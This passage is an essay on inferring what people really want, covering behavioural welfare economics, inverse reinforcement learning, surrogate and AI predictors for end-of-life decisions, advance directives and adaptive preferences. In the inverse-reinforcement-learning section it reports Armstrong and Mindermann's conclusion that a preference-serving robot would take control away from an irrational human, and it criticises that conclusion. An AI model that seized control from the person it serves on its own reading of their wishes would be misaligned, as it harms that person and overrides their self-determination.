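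Purification is convincing when everyone agrees on what a mistake would be. Infante and colleagues mention energy suppliers that sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs. Many households fail to pick the cheapest supplier, and nobody thinks they enjoy paying more. Because the product is the same, we can rank the offers by price without knowing what customers think of them.

The cafeteria example, from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is harder. Customers tend to take whichever food the director displays most prominently. Joe, for example, takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. The director wants to make her customers better off "as judged by themselves", a standard Sunstein and Thaler use to defend nudges, which steer people without removing any options. They take this standard to mean what the customers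 would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. So the director has to find out which food Joe would take under those conditions.

The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a way to calculate such answers. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical medical risks. His survey answers conflict with expected utility theory, under which a rational person weights the value of each outcome by its probability. The doctor fits a psychological model to them that allows for a special dislike of losses and a tendency to give some probabilities too much or too little weight. She then removes these two quirks from the model and uses the rest to choose for him.

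A pair of choices known as the Allais paradox shows what such a correction involves. In one situation, people can have $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain $500,000. In the other, they can have an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and many of the same people take the bigger prize. Write *u* for how much someone values a prize, and let *u*(nothing) be 0. The first choice implies that

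*0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000),*

and the second implies the reverse, so no way of valuing the prizes fits both. In the psychological model, these people treat the step from 99% to certainty as bigger than the step from 10% to 11%. The doctor would replace their weights with the actual probabilities.

Infante and colleagues ask where the error is supposed to be. The people making these choices have just been told the probabilities and could repeat them correctly. They choose as if they had false beliefs about the odds, but nothing suggests that they do. The statistician Leonard Savage made the popular choices himself, although they violated his own axioms. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets, reversed his preference in the second situation, and felt that he had corrected an error. Like Ana, who was torn between the bakery and the research ship,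 he had followed one of several possible lines of reflection. Another might have led him to reverse his preference in the first situation instead.

Infante and colleagues object to the doctor claiming that she has discovered preferences the patient had all along, but not to her tidying up his answers so that she can use her model.

### Would perfect reasoning help Joe choose?

Infante and colleagues test whether error-free reasoning would settle Joe's choice by imagining SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and access to all published information. Otherwise he is exactly like Joe and feels what Joe feels. In the cafeteria, he knows precisely what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If he concluded that the fruit was worth more, he would have the willpower to take it.

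But there may be no fact about how much pleasure a given amount of health is worth to Joe, and more intelligence wouldn't create one. Suppose SuperReasoner's reasoning leaves the matter open. He still feels inclined, as Joe does, towards whichever food is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following that inclination. His choice can therefore depend on the display too, so it doesn't help the director work out what Joe prefers. A defender of purification could insist that a fully rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner could meet that requirement by adopting an arbitrary ranking, but this would give the director no evidence of Joe's preferences.

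Infante and colleagues conclude that purification works only if there is an *inner rational agent*, with complete and consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. They know of no psychological evidence for such an agent.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of their targets, replied that one can sometimes tell what a person would prefer without assuming any inner agent. Suppose Joe is generally concerned about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, and that he therefore has a latent preference for fruit.

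Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply to Hausman in *‘On the Econ within’* by describing more of Joe's outlook. Joe also thinks that life's small pleasures matter and that people can be too constrained by their earlier resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry. But if he had reached the counter and found that he hadn't brought enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. To call the cake a mistake, Hausman has to treat Joe's judgement at the mirror as the authoritative one. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self may not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

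This seems a good answer for the Joe they describe. Hausman's argument is stronger for a different Joe, who says with the cake in his hand that he wishes he weren't taking it. That Joe makes the same judgement at the counter and at the mirror, but acts against it. The director can't use a record of what the two Joes bought to tell them apart.

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, asks whether a latent preference is supposed to exist already in the person's mind or is only what they would want in better circumstances. If it already exists, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe of people who make the popular Allais choices. If it is hypothetical, it may have little to do with the actual person. For example, an idealised version of someone who knows every street has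 no use for the map that the actual person needs.

Defenders have since tried to tie the hypothetical preference more closely to the actual person by appealing to *structural rationality*. Someone is structurally rational if his attitudes fit together, however he came by them. On this proposal, Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if his attitudes fitted together but otherwise stayed as close as possible to his actual ones. Suppose he intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and knows that the choice is up to him, but intends to take the cake. If he intended to take the fruit instead, his attitudes would fit together, and we can say this without assuming that he has an inner agent.

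But Joe's attitudes would also fit together if he gave up the intention to stay healthy, and that too is only one change. Defenders can favour keeping the intention because health is generally good for people. This is consistent if they treat a person's preferences as evidence of what is good for him rather than as what makes it good. It may well be a sensible way to judge Joe's welfare, but a director who picks fruit for this reason is relying on a common opinion about health rather than on anything particular to Joe. In Ben-Moshe's terms, her standard has become external, and she shouldn't present the decision as Joe's own.

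### Counting only the choices that don't reverse

The economists Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid guessing at hidden preferences. As Thoma explains, they first discard choices that are clearly mistakes, for instance because the person couldn't process the relevant information. They then conclude that one option is better for someone than another only if, in the remaining choices, he never chooses the second when the first is available.

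Suppose the cafeteria also sells a stale sandwich, which Joe never takes if he can have cake or fruit. Then cake and fruit are both better for him than the sandwich. But he sometimes takes cake over fruit and sometimes the reverse, so neither is better than the other. Bernheim and Rangel advise the planner to accept this ambiguity.

Infante and colleagues find the criterion "rather unhelpful" unless the economist first discards enough choices. That matters to the director, who has to put something at the front of the counter. Thoma thinks that Bernheim and Rangel are right to leave such cases unresolved. A post on the LSE blog supports this view on the grounds that desires for things like health or tastiness are vague, and there may be several permissible ways to trade them off. Someone who trades them off differently on different days needn't be making a mistake on any of those days. If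 so, Joe's own wishes don't settle what should go at the front, and the criterion rightly leaves the question open, which stops the director from claiming that he really wants the fruit.

How much remains undecided depends on which choices the economist discards. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one when they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, even if the delivery time was the same. Consider a worker who picks an apple after lunch and a chocolate bar at the end of the afternoon. If hunger impairs his judgement, the economist should discard the late choice, and the apple is better for him. But hunger may instead remind him what it will be like to want a snack next week, in which case his choice after lunch is the badly informed one and the chocolate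 bar is better. If she keeps both choices, she can't determine which snack is better for him.

In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira discusses a similar example. Norah chooses an apple a week in advance, but when the day comes and she can choose again, she takes a Snickers. She may have lost self-control, or she may have found out what she felt like eating.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, report that economists still have no agreed way to handle such cases, and argue that economists should state which values they rely on. An economist might believe that what is good for Joe doesn't depend on irrelevant features of the setting, and also believe in consumer sovereignty, the view that whatever he chooses in a setting is best for him there. These views are compatible as long as his choices are stable, but if he chooses cake or fruit depending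 on how they are displayed, she has to give one up.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev are most reluctant to give up *normative individualism*. In their version, an option can be better for someone only if he would choose it in at least one setting. This prevents the director from deciding that Joe would be best off with boiled cabbage, which he never takes. It doesn't help her choose between cake and fruit, because he sometimes takes each. For such cases they propose a weakened form of consumer sovereignty, which they call consumer autonomy, and say economists should do more to explain what an error is.

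### Five explanations of the same lunch

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation still couldn't discover which of the person's choices were errors. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers what people want from how they behave.

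They describe a person by two things. A *reward function*, R, gives a number for how much he wants each action in each situation. A *planner*, p, turns these wants into behaviour, and includes all his skill, biases and blunders. What he does across all situations is his *policy*, π, so that

*p(R) = π.*

The observer knows π and has to work back to p and R.

Suppose the director has also tried putting the two foods side by side, and Joe then takes the fruit. His whole policy is to take cake if it is in front and fruit otherwise. At least five explanations fit it perfectly (the numbers are made up):

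| What Joe wants | How he chooses | What would serve him |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit (fruit 1, cake 0) | He adds 2 points to whatever is in front, then takes the food with the higher total | Fruit |
| Cake (fruit −1, cake 0) | He reverses the sign of every reward, then does the same | Cake |
| Whatever he takes (1 for the food he takes with each display, 0 for the other) | He always takes the food he wants more | What he already takes |
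| To avoid whatever he takes (−1 for the food he takes with each display, 0 for the other) | He always takes the food he wants less | The other food |
| Nothing (0 for both) | He follows a fixed rule: cake if it is in front, otherwise fruit | Nothing in particular |

The mathematics behind this is short. For any reward function whatever, there is a planner that ignores it and produces π, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Reversals also cancel. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite. Then

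*(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,*

and a Joe who wants the opposite things and pursues them backwards behaves exactly like the original one. The director can't escape by asking Joe, because his answers are part of his behaviour. A Joe who wanted cake and did everything backwards would tell her that he wanted fruit.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't help here, although most people would use that preference to reject the backwards Joe as absurdly contrived. The preference, known as Occam's razor, usually helps when many theories fit the same data. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

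Applying the planner to the reward function in any explanation of Joe gives his policy, so the shortest program for the policy alone is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any full explanation. Turning the policy into any of the last three explanations in the table takes very little extra code, so they are among the simplest explanations available. Reversing two signs also takes very little code, so the backwards cake-lover is about as simple as the distracted fruit-lover.

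The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer than these, because it has to contain exact information about a real person's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, can change how much he will pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in him. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the accepted explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. Their results also require a "reasonable" programming language, since someone who already knew the right explanation could design a language in which it was a single character. They also find that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference.

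Almost everyone accepts that people mostly go after what they want, and this assumption is enough to rule out the idea that Joe hates everything he eats. The result matters more for ordinary disputes, which have the same structure. The director could put Joe's response to the display into his planner, as a bias, or into his reward function, as part of the taste for spontaneity that Infante and colleagues gave him. She has the same choice about his hunger in the late afternoon. Both options lead her to the same predictions about his behaviour but to different conclusions about what is good for him.

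Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human", though they admit that their mathematics doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. Suppose a robot operates on the assumption that Joe wants fruit and that prominent cake distracts him. When the cake is in front, it calculates that Joe's own choice earns him 0, whereas taking control of his hand would earn him 1. If Joe really wants what he takes, the robot's intervention only harms him, and no record of his earlier lunches would have revealed the mistake.

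### Sharing and testing assumptions about error

In practice, people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Nobody could have learned these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

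Observing how someone thinks might help reveal their preferences. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which he can beat only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. If she stays in the game because she wants his money, she has probably worked out that he is unlikely to have those cards. But she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, in which case she has judged from his confidence that he does have them. An observer who could see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which she wanted, but would first need to know what the processes in her brain represented. The observer could also watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting that would require assumptions about her rationality too.

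People's shared assumptions also have limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In experiments on the Allais paradox, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change how people assess their own values.

An observer may also agree with someone about what counts as consistent without knowing whether he wants to be consistent. The forum post *Do I contradict myself?* describes a person whose favourite film depends on his mood. He would like more control over his moods, and might get rid of some very negative ones, but he doesn't want to stop having moods. Someone who purified his taste in films would remove variation he wants to keep.

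Some assumptions about error can be partly tested. If the director thinks the display merely distracts Joe, she can predict that he will take fruit when the two foods are side by side, won't pay extra for whatever is in front, and will be annoyed when she shows him how often his lunch depended on the display. If he shrugs and says he likes being surprised, she should doubt her explanation. This test relies on the assumption that Joe's reaction shows what he wants. She can't check this assumption from his behaviour without making another, but few people would ask her to.

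When observers agree about someone's deeper wants, their agreement may reflect values they share rather than what the person wants. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, found that people more readily see someone's true self in behaviour they consider morally good than in behaviour they consider bad, and that what they consider good depends on their own values. In one version of a story, a man believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. In another, he believes that it is acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. Liberal participants were more inclined than conservative ones to locate his true self in the side of him that accepted homosexuality, whether that was his feeling or his belief. De Freitas and colleagues (2018) found the same general belief that the true self is good among misanthropes and in three cultures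 that put less emphasis on the individual.

Participants in these experiments read short stories about strangers, and people may judge someone they have known for years more accurately. But the results suggest that observers can agree about Mark because they share values, even if none of them has learned anything about him. They also suggest that a helper who looks for a person's true self will tend to conclude that he wants what she thinks he should want.

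Ben-Moshe's intern, who believes that Mr R deep down wants to live, could check whether she is projecting her own values onto him. She could show the same facts to colleagues who think it reasonable to refuse life on a ventilator. If they also conclude from his earlier remarks that he would want to live, her own values probably don't explain her judgement. If each colleague instead attributes to him the wish that the colleague would approve of, their answers reflect their own values, and the intern still doesn't know what Mr R wants.

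## How accurately do people predict what a patient would want?

Mr R could still speak and reason, so anyone who doubted the intern's account of him could ask him. Many patients can't answer, for instance because they are in a coma or have advanced dementia, so a *surrogate*, usually a relative, has to decide for them. Surrogates are usually told to use *substituted judgement*, which means making the decision the patient would have made if he were able. For example, a woman whose unconscious father has pneumonia should ask whether he would want antibiotics, not whether she would want them in his place.

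The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the orthodox legal order of standards for surrogates. They first follow any advance directive, the patient's written instructions for his future treatment. If he left none, they use substituted judgement. If they know too little about his wishes, or he has never been able to make such decisions, they fall back on his best interests, which lawyers have traditionally understood as general goods such as comfort and freedom from pain. Many people never write a directive, and no directive covers everything, so a lot depends on how well surrogates predict what the patient would want. Researchers can partly check these predictions against people's own answers, which is unusual for claims about what someone would want.

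### Asking the patient and the surrogate separately

Researchers measure accuracy by studying patients who can still speak for themselves. They describe an imagined illness, ask the patient whether he would want a certain treatment, and separately ask his surrogate to predict his answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks he is unlikely to wake. The question is whether he would want the doctor to try to revive him if his heart stopped. The surrogate's accuracy is the proportion of her predictions that match his answers.

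*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. Surrogates correctly predicted what the patient wanted 68% of the time. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, the 95% confidence interval was 63% to 72%, and accuracy varied with the scenario. Surrogates were right 79% of the time when patients imagined being treated in their current health, but only 58% of the time when patients imagined having dementia, which could leave them needing a surrogate.

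Surrogates chosen by patients predicted their wishes no more accurately than next of kin did, and surrogates who had discussed those wishes with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. The conversations in these studies were mostly informal and took place only once, so longer ones might work better. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a Swiss study of 667 older people, cites research on couples in which planning ahead for medical care didn't predict how accurately people reported their partners' preferences. Discussion seems only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. In the Swiss study, the proportion who were right about their partner's wishes ranged from 35% to 81%, although more than 80% felt they knew those wishes.

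A newer review of dementia research, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), found that surrogates' reported accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. The reviewers didn't weight the percentages by study size, so a small study could count as much as a large one. The median is close enough to the 2006 figure to suggest that surrogates haven't become much better at predicting what patients want.

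### How good is 68%?

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) goes too far in calling surrogates no more reliable than chance, since random guessing would make them right only half the time on yes-or-no questions. But beating chance isn't enough to show that a surrogate knows the patient. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) cites an American survey in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A stranger who had read that survey could answer "no" to that question for every patient and be right about three-quarters of the time, so a surrogate's accuracy is evidence that she knows the patient only if it is higher than that.

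The patients' answers aren't a fixed target either. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes a review by Auriemma and colleagues in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Some of these changes may be noise. Suppose a patient has a settled preference about each treatment but has a chance *e*, on any given day, of answering against it. If his slips are independent, he gives the same answer on two days with probability

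*(1 − e)² + e².*

If he repeats himself on 70% of questions, *e* is about 0.18. A surrogate who knew his settled preferences perfectly would then match his answers only 82% of the time. One who scored 68%, and whose own mistakes had nothing to do with his slips, would be right about his settled preferences roughly 78% of the time. (The 70% is only an illustration, since the review counted patients who changed their minds and not answers that changed.)

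On this model, the 68% figure understates surrogates' accuracy, but if patients really change their minds, it may be too high. People often misjudge beforehand what life with a disability would be like, and a surrogate who correctly remembers what her husband said when he was healthy may be wrong about what he would want after a year of illness. Shalowitz and colleagues also suspect that surrogates do worse when making real decisions, because they are grieving and have to take in complicated medical facts.

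Some surrogates know what a patient cares about and still misjudge what the patient would want. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed that they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Some of the mismatches between their choices and their partner's may have come from different attitudes to risk. A wife may know that her husband loves his independence and fears dying, but not how he would trade one off against the other, and so accept a risk of severe disability that he wouldn't.

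The score also counts every mistake equally, whether a surrogate lets someone die who wanted treatment or prolongs the life of someone who wanted to be left alone. Two surrogates who both score 68% could therefore do very different kinds of harm.

### Predicting from similar patients

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a patient's wishes from his prognosis alone. It assumes that he wants life-saving treatment if it has at least a 1% chance of leaving him able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise he doesn't. They applied the rule to the scenarios from the earlier studies that gave enough information. It predicted patients' answers correctly in 78.5% of cases, while surrogates were correct in 78.4% of cases in the same scenarios.

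Both scores are higher than 68%, probably because the usable scenarios were easy, such as coma or the patient's current health. Many scenarios also described recovery only as "unlikely", so the researchers had to treat that as meaning a chance below 1%. Still, knowing the patient gave surrogates no measurable advantage over a rule that would have given the same answer for anybody in the same situation.

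In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal called the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, attitudes and relevant experiences, and about what treatment they would want in various situations. When a patient couldn't speak for himself, a statistical model would compare him with the people surveyed and estimate how likely he was to want a given treatment.

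In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning, based on survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland. They trained one model on demographic facts alone, another on information likely to be in hospital records, and a third on richer information about each person's preferences. The models' average accuracy was at most 70.6%. Starke and colleagues describe this as equal to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates, but those estimates come from other studies, in which different people answered different questions. The result is promising as a first attempt, but it doesn't show that the model would predict a particular patient's wishes better than that patient's spouse would.

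A predictor also has to be trained on the right answers. A BMJ blog post describes a plan to train a "smart resuscitation decision assistant" at a university hospital. The plan soon raised the question of what the assistant should predict. It could predict the instruction in the patient's file, the instruction the patient would have wanted there, the instruction the patient and doctor would have agreed on after discussion, or whether staff would in fact try to restart the patient's heart. Only the second is substituted judgement, and hospital records don't contain it.

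Medical records may reflect some patients' wishes less accurately than others'. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this to both cultural differences and historical mistrust. A model trained on such records could predict that a Black patient probably wants resuscitation, even though some of the patients in those records may have wanted a peaceful death but not trusted the hospital that offered it.

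### Learning from the patient's own words

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), by the bioethicist Brian Earp and his colleagues, proposed training a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, interviews, questionnaires and medical records. In their example, the model's output might include a 1990 email in which John told a friend about a father who couldn't communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive like that. A surrogate could weigh that email against everything else she knows about John, which she can't do with a statistic about men of his age.

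Nobody has shown yet that personalised preference prediction works for medical decisions. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that they haven't completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They are encouraged by Starke and colleagues' result, and by a study in which a language model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, close to how reliably people repeat their own answers two weeks later. Studies still need to test whether language models can also predict people's decisions about ventilators.

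Critics point out that people present themselves selectively on social media, and that a language model may change its answer when someone rewords the question. Before building their own predictor, Starke and the physician Ralf Jox raised the more worrying possibility that a model trained on one patient's writing might still give whatever view is most common in the much larger body of text it learned from first. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that better training might solve.

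A model could have high average accuracy and still be wrong about patients whose wishes are unusual. If most people would not want to be kept alive in a coma, a model that answered "no" for every coma patient would score well, but it would be wrong about everyone who did want to be kept alive. Personalised prediction was supposed to matter for these patients in particular, so anyone testing such a model should report its accuracy for patients who disagree with the majority.

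Even a good test can't show whether a prediction was right for a particular patient, as Earp and colleagues explain. The patient may have left no record of what he wants, and he can't be asked now, or ever if he dies without treatment. If he recovers and says he is glad of the decision, the illness may have changed what he wants, much as Ana's first year in the bakery made her glad to have started there. These difficulties apply equally to surrogates' predictions, so Earp and colleagues think it sensible to compare the available methods on hypothetical scenarios and use the best one. In most cases, they would have the predictor advise surrogates rather than replace them.

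### Would patients want to be decided for in this way?

An accurate prediction could still be the wrong thing to act on. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) describes a common objection to statistical predictors: a patient's treatment should be guided by his own values, and his race, age or income are not values. Personalised predictors partly answer this objection because they use the patient's own writing, such as his emails, which can express what he cared about.

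A patient may object to having software predict their preferences, however accurate it is. Suppose a woman would refuse a ventilator but wants her husband to make the decision, even if he might get it wrong. Perhaps she thinks that dying is a family matter, or dislikes the idea of software reading her letters. Using a predictor would then go against her wishes even if it was right about the ventilator. Her wish about who decides is a *higher-order* preference, which is a preference about one's preferences and can include how others find them out and act on them. In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz argues that this type of objection gives at least some reason against predictors, as strong as the other objections from autonomy, even if it isn't enough to reject predictors.

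The natural reply is to ask people while they can still answer. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that an advance directive could let people choose between a named surrogate and the predictor. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal by other bioethicists to have the predictor draft a directive, which the person then corrects while still competent. This seems the best use of the technology so far, because the person can confirm or correct predictions that nobody could otherwise check.

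Some patients never fill in any form, so someone has to choose a default for them. Surveys suggest that most patients would prefer the more accurate method, even over one that spared their families stress. But concluding from this that a particular patient would accept a statistical predictor is itself a statistical prediction. A woman who wants her husband to decide would have the predictor imposed on her because other patients prefer it. A default that let a close relative decide after seeing the prediction would probably serve her better and do the others little harm, provided that the relative took the prediction seriously.

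### Margo

People can know exactly what a patient would once have chosen and still disagree about what to do. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in seemingly random order and didn't seem to remember people's names. He called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. The directive would show what she had wanted, so no one would need to predict it.

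Dworkin thinks Margo's doctors should let her die, for reasons that Carter (2022) reconstructs in *Advance Directives*. Dworkin holds that we respect people's decisions because they allow people to lead lives that express their own character. He rejects the view that we should respect them because people know their own interests best, since many, such as persistent smokers, plainly don't. On his view, Margo can no longer lead a life that expresses her character, so her advance directive is her last exercise of that ability.

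Dworkin also denies that treatment would be good for Margo. People have *experiential* interests, in things they enjoy while they are happening, and *critical* interests, in having what they value come about whether or not they experience it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who wants his beautiful wooden boat preserved. It makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thinks Margo's wish to avoid the indignity of dementia is a critical interest, and that she still has it even though she can no longer understand it.

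The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser answers that treatment decisions can only affect the present and the future. The doctor is treating a contented woman and can no longer do anything for the one who signed the form. Dresser also doubts that people divide their interests as neatly as Dworkin does, since many take life one day at a time. The earlier Margo didn't know what living with dementia would be like or what treatments would be available. Dresser has even suggested that someone whose psychology changes this drastically may no longer be the same individual, in which case following the directive would let one person decide about another's life.

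Dworkin's boat example is a good reply to the claim that past wishes never matter, but it is less good as an argument for letting Margo die. Preserving a boat harms nobody, whereas honouring Margo's old wish would take away something she enjoys now. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, adds that the two interests differ in size, because a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, while the present patient's survival is at stake.

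Carter defends treating Margo without giving up substituted judgement. She asks what Margo would authentically prefer given her *present* settled dispositions. Adapting an idea from the philosopher John Christman, she counts a preference as authentic if the person wouldn't be deeply alienated from it on reflection. Margo can't reflect on her life in this way, so her carers must imagine her as she is now but able to reflect, and ask whether she would disown her contentment or her directive. Since Margo is happy every day and shows no sign of distress about how her life is ending, Carter concludes that she would disown the directive.

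The test also explains why some requests shouldn't count. Dworkin imagined a Jehovah's Witness who begs for a blood transfusion while delirious and would deeply regret having received it. Because his delirium is temporary, his carers should ask what he would want without it. Carter thinks there is no point in asking this about Margo, whose dementia is permanent.

But Margo will never regain the ability to reflect either, and Carter still imagines her with it. If carers may imagine that change, it isn't clear why they must leave out the concerns that would probably come with it. A woman who could again think about her life as a whole might mind how it ended. Carter admits that this is conceivable but says that nothing in Margo's present behaviour supports it. That is true, but such evidence would be hard to find in someone who can no longer have the thought. Carter and Dworkin each extrapolate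 from a different Margo, and no fact about her determines which one to start from. It may be simpler to say that Margo likes her life now and that this gives her carers a strong reason to save it, without claiming that a more reflective Margo would agree.

Carter's approach is more useful when a directive gives its reasons. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation partly because she didn't want to live with dementia and partly because it would probably fail and hurt her if she was frail. Her contentment undermines the first reason but not the second, because there is no sign that she has stopped minding pain. Her carers should still let her die peacefully if her heart stops. Carter therefore wants people who write directives to record why they are refusing each treatment.

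### Interpreting will and preferences

Human rights law has also moved towards giving more weight to what people with impaired decision-making want now. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity equal to everyone else's and requires states to provide the support people need to use it. In General Comment No. 1, published in 2014, the UN committee that monitors the treaty interpreted this article as requiring states to replace *substitute decision-making*, which lets someone else decide in a person's supposed best interests, with *supported decision-making*. Supporters may explain the options in plain language, give the person more time or help others understand her gestures, but she still makes the decision.

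When nobody can establish what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the committee says that the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must replace a judgement about best interests. This resembles substituted judgement, but it doesn't require the person ever to have been competent. For example, suppose a man with a profound intellectual disability has never spoken and now needs regular dialysis. He has never made a medical decision that others could use as a guide, but his sister knows that he panics when strangers hold him and is calm when she sits beside him with music on. His doctors can plan the treatment around this. If he still fights it every time, they have to treat that as evidence about his will rather than as a practical nuisance.

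A good best-interests judgement would take these facts into account too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the concept of best interests doesn't require a generic view of what is good for people. The committee dropped the phrase because it has allowed professionals to overrule disabled people in matters that others decide for themselves. That is a fair complaint about how people have used the standard, but a careless or domineering professional could misuse "best interpretation" too.

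The phrase "will and preferences" also presupposes that the two agree. Margo's written will is to die, but her present preference is to carry on painting. The General Comment says that people should specify in a directive when it takes effect and when it lapses. If Margo had written that hers should apply however happy she seemed, her intention would be clear, but that wouldn't explain why her carers should follow the directive against her present wishes.

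Psychiatrists and lawyers have objected most strongly to the committee's insistence that states respect disabled people's decisions even in a crisis. Someone with psychosis may refuse all food because he believes his family is poisoning it. If his supporters can't persuade him otherwise, following his stated preference may kill him, although he doesn't want to die and would eat if he knew the food was safe. The committee could reply that feeding him best interprets his will, which is to live, but it allows such interpretation only when nobody can determine what the person wants, and he is stating his wishes clearly. If supporters may set aside what he says whenever it seems mistaken, they are doing what substitute decision-makers did before, while recording the decision as his.

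Relatives who predict poorly what a patient would say about treatment for dementia won't necessarily do better when the law requires them to interpret his will instead. A few people, such as someone who has been unconscious since birth, have no will for others to interpret. Whoever decides for them will probably choose comfort and freedom from pain, as the best-interests standard would also require.

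## When may someone's contentment be dismissed as adaptation?

Sometimes a person says clearly that she is satisfied with her life, but a helper doesn't believe that she has what she wants. The helper thinks she has only got used to having little, and would want more if she had ever had the chance to have it.

### The fox and the widows

The political theorist Jon Elster coined the term *adaptive preference* for a preference shaped by having few or bad options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster saw the fox as a problem for utilitarians who judge a policy by how far it gives people what they want. If the fox doesn't want the grapes, he loses nothing by being kept out of the vineyard. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason to keep him out.

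In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen describes a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health. Among widows, who were generally more deprived, only 2.5% said so. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme got them talking about their conditions, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

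An official who relied on complaints would have sent the doctors to the widowers and left the village as it was. People who have gone without something all their lives may not expect it or think to mention it. The official would therefore tend to overlook the worst deprivation, which is a strong reason not to decide what people should get by how content they are.

Adaptation is a much weaker reason for overriding someone's preferences than for discounting them when deciding what that person is owed. Begon points out that a preference can be a bad guide to what someone is entitled to without being irrational. The state may owe a village clean water whether or not anyone there minds the old well, and nobody has to drink from the new pipes. If officials also sealed the well, they would need to show that the women who use it were wrong about their own interests, which is harder.

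### Learning, planning and making do

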